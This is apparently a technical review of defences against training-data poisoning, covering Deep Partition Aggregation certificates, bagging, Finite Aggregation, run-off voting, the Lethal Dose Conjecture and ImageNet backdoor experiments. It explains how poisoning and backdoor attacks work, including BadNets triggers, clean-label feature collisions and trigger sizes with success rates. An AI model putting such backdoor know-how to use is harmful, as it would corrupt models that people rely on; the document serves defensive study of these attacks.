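# Certified and Empirical Robustness of Ensemble Defences Against Data Poisoning

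## Data poisoning, voting ensembles and what a certificate proves

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a model's training data to make the model misbehave. The threat exists because developers usually collect some of their training data, such as images and text, from websites, public repositories and paid crowdworkers. Anyone who can place samples in those sources can influence the resulting model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the first known attack took place in 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. It adds that an adversary with limited money could now control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

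Ensemble defences, also called aggregation defences, assume that some poison will get into the training data, and they limit the influence of each poisoned sample. The defender splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. In the simplest version, a poisoned sample can affect only one model's vote. If the winning answer leads by enough votes, the defender can prove that a given number of poisoned samples cannot overturn it. Researchers call this proof a certificate.

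The certificates tend to cover only a small number of poisoned samples. In experiments, the ensembles often withstand far more. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) found this on a reduced-resolution version of the ImageNet photograph collection. Interpreting the gap between the certified and experimental figures requires some care about what each one measures.

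### Kinds of poisoning

Attackers differ in what they want the model to get wrong. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the main aims with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an indiscriminate attack, the poisoned samples rotate the decision boundary so that the classifier generally mistakes stop signs for speed-limit signs. NIST calls this an availability attack, because it makes the model useless to everyone, and notes that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals it. A targeted attack barely moves the boundary and puts only one chosen stop sign, or a small set of them, on the wrong side. In a backdoor attack, the classifier handles ordinary signs well but outputs "speed limit" for any stop sign that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker has also planted in the training data. A backdoor attacker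 therefore has to alter the test input as well as the training set.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. Label flipping alters only the labels of training samples. It is one kind of dirty-label attack, which uses samples whose labels do not match their content. BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced backdoors, is another. The attacker picks random training images, stamps a small patch on them as a trigger, and relabels them as the class that the trigger should produce.

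A clean-label attack keeps the correct label and changes the input too slightly for a human checker to notice. In Poison Frogs, a targeted attack from 2018, the attacker takes an image x from one class and finds a small perturbation δ that brings x + δ close to the target image z in the network's internal features φ, by minimising ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖². A network fine-tuned on x + δ with its correct label then tends to give z that label too. This attack depends on features that stay fixed during training. For networks trained from scratch, later attacks used gradient matching, which chooses the perturbations so that training on the poisoned samples moves the model's parameters in a direction that makes it misclassify the target.

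These differences affect how many samples an attacker needs. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones but are the more realistic threat. An attack result therefore applies only to the kind of attack tested. The certificates described below hold for all of these kinds, provided the defender runs the training. In the original BadNets scenario, a customer outsources training to a dishonest third party, so a certificate guarantees nothing because the attacker controls the procedure it describes.

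### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the now-standard aggregation defence, usually shortened to DPA. Later designs keep its central idea but change how the samples are distributed or how the votes are counted.

The defender first chooses a number of partitions, k. A hash function maps each training sample to an integer, and the remainder when that integer is divided by k is the number of the sample's partition. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the integer. With k = 16, an image whose pixel values sum to 391,237 leaves a remainder of 5 and goes into partition 5.

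The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender instead assigned samples to the k partitions in rotation, following file order, an attacker who inserted one image at the top of the file would shift every later image into the next partition and change all k partitions. With a hash, an inserted image lands in one partition and every other image stays where it was.

Wang and Feizi replaced the pixel sum with a weighted sum, using random weights and arithmetic modulo a prime just above 2^48. They did this partly because other researchers had wrongly assumed that attackers could easily steer poisoned samples into a partition of their choice. The weighted hash makes such steering harder, but the guarantee holds even if an attacker succeeds.

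Next, the defender trains one base model on each partition. Training has to be reproducible, because otherwise a base model's vote could change between runs even without poison. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each partition before training, so that their original order has no effect, and use the partition's number as a fixed random seed.

At test time every base model classifies the input, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes. This is usually called a "majority vote", although the winning class does not need more than half the votes. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller index wins. This rule is arbitrary, but because it is fixed, the defender can work out in advance which class would win each tie.

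Voting ensembles are much older than DPA and were designed for other purposes. In subset aggregation, a classical technique for improving accuracy, each model trains on its own random draw from the data. One standard recommendation is to give each model half of the samples, in which case a single poisoned sample would appear in the training data of about half the models. Disjoint partitions limit it to one model, but each of the k base models then sees only about 1/k of the data and is less accurate as a result.

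### The certificate and its proof

Let W be the number of votes for the winning class on some test input, and let R be the number of votes for a rival class. Let t be 1 if the rival has the smaller class index, so that it would win a tie, and 0 if it does not. The certificate for that input is

ρ = ⌊ (W − max(R + t)) / 2 ⌋

where the maximum runs over all rival classes and the brackets mean rounding down. The theorem of Levine and Feizi states that if an attacker inserts and removes at most ρ training samples in total, the ensemble trained on the poisoned data still outputs the same class for this input.

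The certificate holds because each inserted or removed sample belongs to exactly one partition, so at most ρ partitions change. Training on an unchanged partition produces the same base model, which casts the same vote, so at most ρ votes change. In the worst case, all ρ votes move from the winner to a single rival, which leaves the winner with W − ρ votes and the rival with R + ρ. The winner still wins if W − ρ ≥ R + ρ + t, or equivalently 2ρ ≤ W − (R + t). Since ρ is half the smallest value of W − (R + t) over all rivals, rounded down, the inequality holds for every rival.

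The argument only counts partitions and treats every altered partition as a lost vote. It does not depend on any property of neural networks or images, or on the attacker's methods. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) study label-flipping attacks in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, and state the underlying worst-case assumption that a single flipped label can change a base model's prediction. A certificate that relies only on this assumption and the votes is a black-box certificate.

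The formula would be exact if, as assumed, one sample could switch any base model to any class. An attacker with ρ + 1 samples could then place each in a different partition, move ρ + 1 votes to the strongest rival class and change the ensemble's prediction. To the extent that real base models withstand more than one poisoned sample, the ensemble can tolerate more poisoning than its certificate guarantees.

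### A worked example

Suppose that 16 base models classify a photograph, and that 11 vote for dog, 4 for cat and 1 for bird. The classes are indexed alphabetically, so cat and bird would both win a tie against dog. The formula gives (11 − 5) / 2 = 3 against cat and (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5 against bird. Cat is the closer rival, so the certificate is 3.

| Votes moved from dog to cat | Dog | Cat | Bird | Output |
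|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 | 1 | dog |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | dog |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 | dog |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | dog |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | cat |

Each vote that switches from dog to cat narrows the lead by two, so the formula divides by two. After three switches dog still leads 8 to 7, and a fourth puts cat ahead 8 to 7.

The tie rule doesn't affect the certificate here because dog's lead of 7 is odd. It would if the votes were 10 for dog, 4 for cat and 2 for bird. Moving three votes from dog to cat would then produce a tie at 7, which cat would win, so the certificate would be 2. If dog had the smaller index instead, the certificate would be 3.

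Four is the smallest number of poisoned samples that the proof fails to rule out, but four would not necessarily succeed against the original 11 votes. The attacker would have to get one sample into each of four partitions, and each sample would have to change its base model's vote. At least three of those votes would have to go from dog to cat. The fourth change would only have to take a vote from dog or give one to cat, because cat wins a tie.

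Even if all 16 base models in the example voted for dog, the certificate would be only 7, or 8 if dog had the smallest index of all the classes. In general, the certificate cannot exceed k/2, so certifying a prediction against 100 poisoned samples requires at least 200 base models, each trained on a correspondingly small share of the data.

### What counts as one change

The theorem's budget counts insertions and removals. Altering a training image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may hash to a different partition. A certificate of 3 therefore covers three inserted images, but only one altered image plus one insertion or removal. This matters for BadNets-style backdoor experiments, where the attacker usually stamps and relabels images already in the training set.

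For attackers who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi prove the same formula, but with each flipped label counting as only one change. Their semi-supervised variant, SS-DPA, ignores labels when assigning images to partitions, so a flipped label affects only one partition. The base models can also learn from all of the images, without their labels, because a label-flipping attacker cannot change the images.

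Backdoor attacks need a further qualification, because the attacker also changes the test input. The theorem compares an ensemble trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data, on the same input. For a backdoor, that input is the photograph with the trigger already on it. If the cleanly trained ensemble still recognises the dog in that photograph, with a certificate of 3, then three inserted samples cannot make the trigger work on it. The votes on the photograph without the trigger cannot establish this. Wang and Feizi state explicitly that aggregation protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would not succeed without poisoned training data.

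A certificate of this sort applies to one test input. In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang used the phrase "certified defence" for a bound on a model's overall accuracy under poisoning, which holds provided that the clean training data and the test data come from similar distributions. Levine and Feizi make no assumption about where the data come from, and they can tell the user which individual predictions are safe.

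### The metrics

Certified accuracy summarises the individual certificates across a test set. At a budget r, it is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose certificate is at least r. At r = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy on clean data. It falls as r grows and is zero above k/2. It also gives a guarantee against indiscriminate attacks, since the ensemble still classifies at least that share of the test set correctly whichever r changes the attacker makes.

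Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full poisoning budget separately against each test input. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all the inputs, and the samples that would overturn one prediction may be quite different from those that would overturn another. Certified accuracy is therefore pessimistic in this respect, and later researchers developed collective certificates to account for it.

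Median certified robustness summarises the curve as one number, the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50 per cent. It is undefined when clean accuracy is below 50 per cent. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of 1,000 base models had a clean accuracy of only 44.52 per cent, so it had no median certified robustness.

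Attack success rate, by contrast, is measured by running an attack. It is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Wang and Feizi measured it for a simple backdoor. They put a black square in the centre of randomly chosen training images, changed the labels of those images to class 0, and trained the ensemble. They then put the same square on all 50,000 validation images and measured the share that the ensemble assigned to class 0. With 1,000 classes, about one validation image in a thousand belongs to class 0, so even a model unaffected by the square should score around 0.1 per cent.

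A low attack success rate is a weaker finding than an unchanged prediction, because the rate counts only changes to the attacker's target class. If the attacker wants class 0 and the square makes the ensemble mistake a dog for a truck, the attack counts as a failure even though the prediction has changed. A certificate rules out a change to any class within its budget.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and failed attacks

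Each test input has a threshold, which is the smallest number of training-set changes that can alter the ensemble's prediction. Finding it by brute force would require retraining the ensemble on every possible poisoned dataset for each number of changes, which is infeasible for any realistic dataset.

A certificate bounds the threshold from below. Mohgaonkar and colleagues define the true certified radius as the largest number of changes under which the prediction always stays the same, which is one less than the threshold. An ordinary certificate gives a number no larger than this radius, and an exact certificate gives the radius itself. A successful attack bounds the threshold from above, because it shows that the number of changes it made is enough to change the prediction.

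For the photograph with 11 votes for dog, the certificate of 3 means the threshold is at least 4. If an attacker inserts 60 images and the ensemble answers "cat", the threshold is somewhere from 4 to 60. If a better attack succeeds with 25 images, the upper bound drops to 25. A tighter proof could raise the lower bound, for instance by showing that some base models withstand several poisoned samples each.

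Suppose instead that the attacker inserts 25 images and the ensemble still outputs "dog". This gives no bound on the threshold, because it shows only that this particular set of 25 images fails. A different set of 25, or of 4, might work. One successful attack proves that an attack of that size exists, but failed attacks can rule one out only if they cover every possible attack of that size.

The attacks used in practice are likely to be weaker than the best possible ones. Even for label flipping, choosing the most damaging labels to flip is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can be far from optimal. Optimising poisoned images against a deep network is harder still, because the attacker has to choose training samples by their effect on a model that has not yet been trained on them. Exact methods for this require too much computation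 when the model has millions of parameters, so practical attacks rely on shortcuts.

Research on evasion attacks, which manipulate test inputs rather than training data, shows how defences without proofs can fail. NIST describes a history of defences that their designers evaluated against relatively weak attacks and that stronger attacks later broke. In one study, Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published empirical defences with attacks tailored to each. A valid certificate rules out such failures within its budget, but any robustness that an ensemble seems to have beyond that budget has only empirical support, as those 13 defences did.

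A wide gap between a certificate and the smallest known successful attack may therefore occur because the proof is too cautious, which puts the threshold well above the certificate, or because the attacks are too weak, which puts the threshold well below the smallest number that has worked so far. Both can be true of the same ensemble, and the width of the gap does not show how much each contributes.

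The same reasoning applies to accuracy over a whole test set. Certified accuracy at a budget r is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst attack of that size, and the accuracy measured under any actual attack of that size is an upper bound on it. Above k/2 changes, certified accuracy is zero, so the lower bound is trivial and an attack's success or failure neither contradicts nor confirms the theorem.

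## How many poisoned samples aggregation defences can certify

A DPA certificate cannot exceed k/2, so 50 base models can certify at most 25 insertions and removals, even if they all agree. A better rule for counting the votes would not raise this limit. Suppose 25 models vote for dog and 25 for cat. An attacker could have produced this split by changing 25 votes in an ensemble that was unanimous for either class. Whichever class the rule outputs, 25 changes are enough to overturn a unanimous vote for the other.

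The ceiling depends on the assumption that one poisoned sample can change any base model's vote. White-box certificates replace that assumption with knowledge of the base models. Using them, Mohgaonkar and colleagues in some cases certified more label flips with 10 partitions than with 1,000.

The ceiling also assumes that a poisoned sample alters only one partition, which matters when researchers extend DPA to other kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to graphs, where one poisoned object could alter several partitions if the hash function is badly chosen. If each object could alter two, the ceiling would drop to k/4. The paper's hash assigns an edge to a partition using the features of the two nodes it connects, so a poisoned edge alters only one partition. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language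 Generation* (2026) applies DPA certificates to text by treating the choice of each token as a classification.

### Why k cannot simply be raised

A defender can get larger certificates by training more base models, but each one is then trained on less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median certificate in the table is the median certified robustness, counted in insertions and removals.

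| Dataset | k | Images per partition | Base model accuracy | Ensemble's clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
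| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The certificate is roughly k/2, where k is the number of partitions, multiplied by the winner's lead as a share of all votes. Raising k usually reduces that lead. On CIFAR-10, raising k from 50 to 250 reduced the lead corresponding to the median certificate from about 36 per cent of the votes to about 4 per cent, so the median certificate fell from 9 to 5. MNIST digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so the lead shrank more slowly as k increased, from about 75 to 34 per cent, and the median certificate rose a little.

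The best certificates in the table cover 0.85 per cent of the training set on MNIST, 0.05 per cent on GTSRB and 0.018 per cent on CIFAR-10.

The best number of partitions, k, depends on the poisoning budget, which the median does not show. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports DPA's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. At 10 changes, certified accuracy is slightly higher with 50 partitions (46.44 per cent) than with 250 (44.31 per cent). At 20 changes, 250 partitions give 34.01 per cent and 50 give only 19.36 per cent. With 50 partitions, DPA cannot certify any image past 25 changes, while with 250 it still certifies 13.55 per cent of the test images at 50 changes.

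### Label flipping

SS-DPA, the semi-supervised variant for label-flipping attacks, gives far larger certificates, though these are measured in label flips. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Levine and Feizi first trained a single feature extractor on the unlabelled images with SimCLR. Each base model was a linear classifier on those features, fitted to the labels in its own partition.

| Dataset | k | Ceiling (k/2) | Clean accuracy | Median certificate (flips) |
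|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 1,500 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 125 | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | 89.02% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 25 | 97.09% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 200 | 95.80% | 176 |

With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, each base model in either variant trains on about 50 labelled images. Its accuracy is 75.83 per cent with the shared features and 23.20 per cent without them. The ensemble with shared features therefore keeps a wide lead at this number of partitions, where ordinary DPA has no median certificate. The best earlier method had certified 175 flips on CIFAR-10.

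These figures do not apply to attackers who can change images, because all the base models share one feature extractor and a single poisoned image could affect every vote.

### Random subsamples instead of partitions

Several researchers have tried to get larger certificates from the same amount of data. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020), developed at the same time as Levine and Feizi's work, builds on bagging, a classical ensemble method. Each base model trains on s samples drawn at random, with replacement, from all N training samples. A poisoned sample can end up in the training sets of several base models, but most of these sets won't contain it if s is small.

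If an attacker alters r samples, a random subsample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/N)^s. In the worst case, every model whose subsample contains poison switches from the winning class to the runner-up. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

2 × [1 − (1 − r/N)^s] < p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a model trained on a random clean subsample votes for the winner and for the runner-up. With N = 60,000, s = 100 and r = 100, about 15.4 per cent of subsamples contain poison, so the winner needs a lead of at least 30.7 percentage points. In this setting, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1 per cent of the MNIST test images.

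Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so they trained 1,000 models and used the votes to compute statistical bounds on p₁ and p₂. The resulting certificates are probabilistic, with 99.9 per cent confidence that all those issued for the 10,000 test images are correct. Wang and colleagues object that a deployed system has no fixed number of inputs, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as more inputs arrive.

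Jia and colleagues also proved that their certificate is tight, meaning no larger one is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. For any number of poisoned samples above the certified number, some algorithm with the same vote probabilities produces an ensemble that fails or ties. That algorithm need not resemble a neural network, so the proof does not show how many poisoned samples an ensemble of real networks can withstand.

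An altered image counts as one change in bagging and two in DPA, so their results at the same number of changes are not directly comparable. On MNIST, DPA with 1,200 partitions certifies 92.11 per cent of test images at 100 changes, slightly more than bagging. But altering 100 images counts as 200 changes in DPA, and at 200 changes it certifies 86.45 per cent.

The CIFAR-10 results are similar. Wang and colleagues report more than 46 per cent for DPA at 10 changes and about 34 per cent at 20, compared with less than 40 and less than 25 per cent for bagging and a related randomised method. DPA is clearly ahead if the attacker inserts images. Its advantage may disappear if the attacker alters ten existing images, because DPA counts these as 20 changes and its figure is then about 34 per cent.

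*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li et al., 2022) later replaced bagging's random draws with hash-based subsampling. Like DPA's partitions, this limits how many base models any one poisoned sample can reach.

### Overlapping subsets

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation also reuses samples but keeps the certificates deterministic. The defender hashes the training set into kd small partitions, copies each into d of kd larger subsets, and trains one base model on each subset. As in ordinary DPA, which is the case d = 1, each base model sees about 1/k of the data and a poisoned sample reaches 1/k of the models.

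The advantage is that the defender knows which d models share a given partition and how they vote. Suppose d = 4 and the four models that use a partition cast two votes for dog, one for cat and one for bird. At worst, a poisoned sample in that partition makes all four vote for cat. Dog's lead over cat then shrinks by two for each former dog vote and by one for the bird vote, five in total. Without knowing the votes, the defender would have to assume a loss of eight. To compute the certificate, the defender adds up these losses, starting with the most damaging partitions, until they exceed the lead.

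How much Finite Aggregation can gain over DPA depends on how close the vote is. Let m be the winner's lead as a share of all votes. DPA certifies about km/2 changes. Since the most damaging partitions do at least average damage, Finite Aggregation can certify at most km/(1 + m). This limit is nearly twice DPA's certificate when the vote is close, but both equal k/2 when the vote is unanimous.

In practice the gains were modest. With d = 32 and k = 50 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 10 changes rose from 46.44 to 50.31 per cent. The largest gains in the experiments were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues also applied the DPA formula and their own to the same 1,600 CIFAR-10 models. Their formula gave a larger certificate for 37.92 per cent of test images, by 1.18 changes on average. However, setting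 d = 32 requires training 32 times as many models.

### A second round of voting

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same training but changes how the ensemble counts votes. Plain voting ignores the preferences of any model whose first choice is neither of the two leading classes. In a run-off, the two classes with the most votes advance to a second round, where each base model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

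Suppose that 16 models cast 8 votes for dog, 4 for cat, 2 for bird and 2 for frog, and that ties go to the alphabetically first class. Under plain voting, moving two votes from dog to cat produces a tie at 6, which cat wins, so the certificate is 1. If the bird and frog models all prefer dog to cat, dog beats cat 12 to 4 in the run-off. The attacker must then move four votes for cat to win that round, which suggests a certificate of 3.

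A run-off also gives the attacker other options, and the certificate has to cover them all. An attacker could push two classes past dog in the first round, keeping dog out of the second. This also takes at least four changes in the example. The attacker could also replace cat with a stronger opponent, such as bird, and then beat dog in the second round. Rezaei and colleagues compute a lower bound on the number of changes each attack needs and take the smallest. The certificate stays at 3 if dog also beats bird and frog by at least 12 to 4.

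Adding the run-off to plain DPA increased certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on GTSRB, without extra training. At small budgets it sometimes lowered certified accuracy by a fraction of a point, because models with little information about an image now influence the result. Training with 250 partitions on CIFAR-10 took about 3 hours, compared with about 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

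Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain of more than 27 points over Finite Aggregation from combining the run-off with "boosted" DPA, which trains several networks on each partition from different random seeds and averages their scores into a single vote. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, where no method can certify more than 25 changes.

| Defence | Networks trained | At 10 changes | At 20 changes |
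|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.44% | 19.36% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32, with run-off | 1,600 | 52.55% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA, 16 networks per partition | 800 | 50.94% | 25.97% |
| Boosted DPA, 32 networks per partition | 1,600 | 60.89% | 46.95% |
| Boosted DPA, 32 networks, with run-off | 1,600 | 61.51% | 47.61% |

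Boosting accounts for almost all of the 27 points, since the run-off adds only 0.66 points at 20 changes. Doubling the number of networks per partition from 16 to 32 adds 21 points here, but in the paper's other comparisons on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, doubling it changed boosted DPA's certified accuracy by less than one point. Some other difference in training may be responsible, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

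### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These successors improve on DPA without changing the order of magnitude of its certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that the task itself limits how many poisoned samples any defence can tolerate, however different from DPA. Under this conjecture, if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, then no defence that trains on N possibly poisoned samples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones.

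The formal version concerns a single test input. Let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts the most likely label with at least a fixed probability τ. The conjecture is that, for every learner and every training set size N, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can reduce the probability of that label to chance level using, in expectation, at most a constant times N/n insertions and removals. The conjecture does not give the value of the constant, which is independent of N and n. The definition excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always answers "dog", because poisoning could not affect them.

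Intuitively, if a learner needs n samples to learn the task and the attacker has poisoned about one sample in n, a random draw of n samples will usually contain at least one poisoned sample.

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three simplified tasks:

- In "bijection uncovering", each class corresponds to exactly one input, as if a perfect feature extractor had already grouped the images and the learner only had to name the groups. With c classes, the learner needs on the order of c samples, and poisoning about 1/c of the training set defeats any defence.
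- In "instance memorisation", there are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner has to memorise each one. It needs on the order of m samples. Only about 1/m of the training set shows any particular input, and an attacker who corrupts that share removes the evidence about its label.
- In "isotropic Gaussian classification", each of c classes forms a round cloud of points of the same width. The learner needs on the order of c/Δ samples, and poisoning about Δ/c of them is enough. Here Δ is small when the test point is almost equally far from the two nearest class centres, which makes the input both harder to learn and easier to attack.

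They also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible data distributions imply different labels for the same input, and let δ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ clean samples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make N samples from one distribution look exactly like N samples from the other by changing about δN of them. The number of clean samples the learner needs is therefore inversely proportional to the fraction the attacker must change. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it for tasks such as photograph classification, where nobody knows the distributions.

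### A numerical example

Suppose a training set has N = 50,000 images and the best learner needs n = 1,000 clean samples to classify a particular test image. N/n is then 50, so under the conjecture the limit for any defence is on the order of 50 poisoned samples.

A DPA ensemble that uses this learner can have 50 partitions of 1,000 images each. If 30 base models vote for the right class and 10 for the closest rival, DPA certifies 10 changes, or 9 if the rival would win a tie. In general, when the winner's lead is a share m of the votes, DPA certifies about m/2 × N/n changes, which differs from the conjectured limit only by a constant factor. Wang and colleagues therefore call DPA asymptotically optimal if the conjecture holds and the base learner is the most data-efficient one.

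If a better learner achieved the same lead with 500 samples, the defender could use 100 partitions and certify 20 changes. Wang and colleagues tested this on real data by training the base models with stronger data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. On CIFAR-10, the new base models needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and DPA tolerated roughly twice as many changes at similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, they needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the number of tolerated changes more than tripled. The new models also trained for longer and with smaller batches, so augmentation may not explain all of the improvement, but the results show that the original DPA figures were well below what the data allowed.

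An apparent counterexample to the conjecture also turned out to be consistent with it. Defences based on nearest neighbours, which label an input by the training samples most similar to it, had certified robustness to far more poisoned samples than DPA where low clean accuracy was acceptable. If DPA is close to optimal, such a defence must contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues extracted one, a nearest-neighbour rule on hand-designed image features, and DPA reached similar robustness when they used it as the base learner.

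### What the conjecture implies for the gap

If the conjecture holds and the base learner is the most data-efficient one, the true worst-case threshold is at most a constant multiple of the certificate. In the example, the certificate is 10 and the limit is some constant times 50. If that constant were 1, the limit would be 5 times the certificate. The ratio would be the same for a training set of 5 million images with 5,000 partitions, as long as the votes split in the same proportions.

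The augmentation results show that real ensembles do not meet the second condition. When the base learner needs more data than the most data-efficient learner, the certificate falls but the conjectured limit does not change, so the possible gap between them grows. An ensemble whose base learner needs three times as much data as that learner could have a threshold three times further above its certificate.

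The conjecture also concerns the strongest possible attacker. Someone who can only add photographs to a public website, and can't remove any or know the full data distribution, may need many more samples. Suppose the ensemble with a certificate of 10 withstands 1,000 poisoned images in an experiment, which is 20 times the conjectured order of magnitude for any defence. If the conjecture is right, either its hidden constant is at least 20 for this task, or far fewer poisoned images could defeat the ensemble in an attack that the experimenters did not find or did not allow.

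## What happened when attacks exceeded the certified budget

No DPA certificate covers more than k/2 changes, so only experiments can show how an ensemble behaves under larger attacks. Such experiments are rare because the researchers who designed these defences mainly compared them by certified accuracy, which doesn't require running an attack.

An early exception is *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues, 2022), which compared several defences by their robustness to poisoned samples and their side effects. Wang and Feizi cite the benchmark as evidence that aggregation defences, including DPA and Finite Aggregation, also resist practical attacks. The benchmark's abstract gives no budgets or success rates. The figures below come from two later sets of experiments, one on photographs and one on language models.

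### Backdoors on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi used ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained ensembles with k from 3 to 16 and compared them with a single model trained on all the data. Their attack was the black-square backdoor described earlier, with class 0 as the target.

The square was either 16 by 16 pixels, covering a sixteenth of the image, or a single pixel out of 4,096. The number of poisoned images ranged from 32 to 3,843, or 0.0025 to 0.3 per cent of the training set.

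With 16 base models, a certificate can cover at most 8 changes. Even if each stamped image counts as only one change, the smallest attack was 4 times this limit and the largest was 480 times the limit.

These attacks also reached most of the base models. If the hash spreads 32 poisoned images at random over 16 partitions, on average about 14 of them receive at least one poisoned image. Under the certificate's worst-case assumption, all 14 votes would count as lost. With 384 poisoned images, practically every partition contains some.

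The table gives the attack success rates at four budgets.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Average per partition (k = 16) | Success against a single model | Success against 16 base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 pixels | 32 | 2 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 by 16 pixels | 384 | 24 | 98.27% | 97.25% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 80 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 240 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

The one-pixel results show the largest gap between certificate and attack. The certificate covers at most 8 changes, and the attack used 1,281 poisoned images, about 160 times as many. The single model assigned about 33,700 of the 50,000 stamped validation images to class 0. The attack had almost no effect on the ensemble, which assigned 175 images to class 0, compared with the roughly 50 that belong there.

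However, the ensemble's resistance weakened at the largest budget. Tripling the number of poisoned images from 1,281 to 3,843 raised the attack success rate sixfold, although only to 2.13 per cent. The experiments stop there, so they do not show how many one-pixel samples would defeat the ensemble.

With up to 384 poisoned images, the one-pixel trigger failed against the single model as well as the ensemble, so these results do not show whether the defence works. Someone who tested only the ensemble at 384 images might wrongly credit the voting with stopping the attack. The evidence for the defence comes from larger budgets at which the attack succeeded against the single model but failed against the ensemble.

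The larger square was far more effective. With 32 poisoned images, it made the ensemble assign about 11,250 of the 50,000 validation images to class 0, compared with about 35,100 for a single model. With 384 poisoned images, the ensemble assigned only about 500 fewer images to class 0 than the single model did.

Unlike the failed one-pixel attacks, these successful attacks set upper bounds on robustness. For nearly all of the 11,250 images, 32 stamped training images were enough to change the prediction, which is at most 64 changes if each stamped image counts as a removal and an insertion. The certificate ceiling of 8 is therefore at most eight times smaller than a successful attack on those images, though many individual certificates are probably much smaller than 8.

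Part of the explanation may be that class 0 needed few votes to win. When weak base models choose among 1,000 classes, their votes can scatter widely. If no other class has more than three votes, class 0 can win with votes from just four base models that respond to the trigger. The attacker may therefore have succeeded on some images without controlling most of the ensemble.

The two triggers also produce different test inputs, and each stamped photograph has its own threshold, so the table's rows do not support a single claim that the ensemble withstands thousands of poisoned images. An attacker free to choose the trigger would use the larger square and need at most a few hundred poisoned images. The one-pixel result matters for an attacker who must keep the trigger inconspicuous.

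*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that most tests used simple patch triggers and small datasets. Wang and Feizi also used simple, visible patches, but their training set is about 25 times the size of CIFAR-10's.

### The cost in accuracy

The defence greatly reduces accuracy on clean data. The single model classified 52.53 per cent of the validation images correctly (about 26,300), while the ensemble of 16 classified 18.29 per cent correctly (about 9,100).

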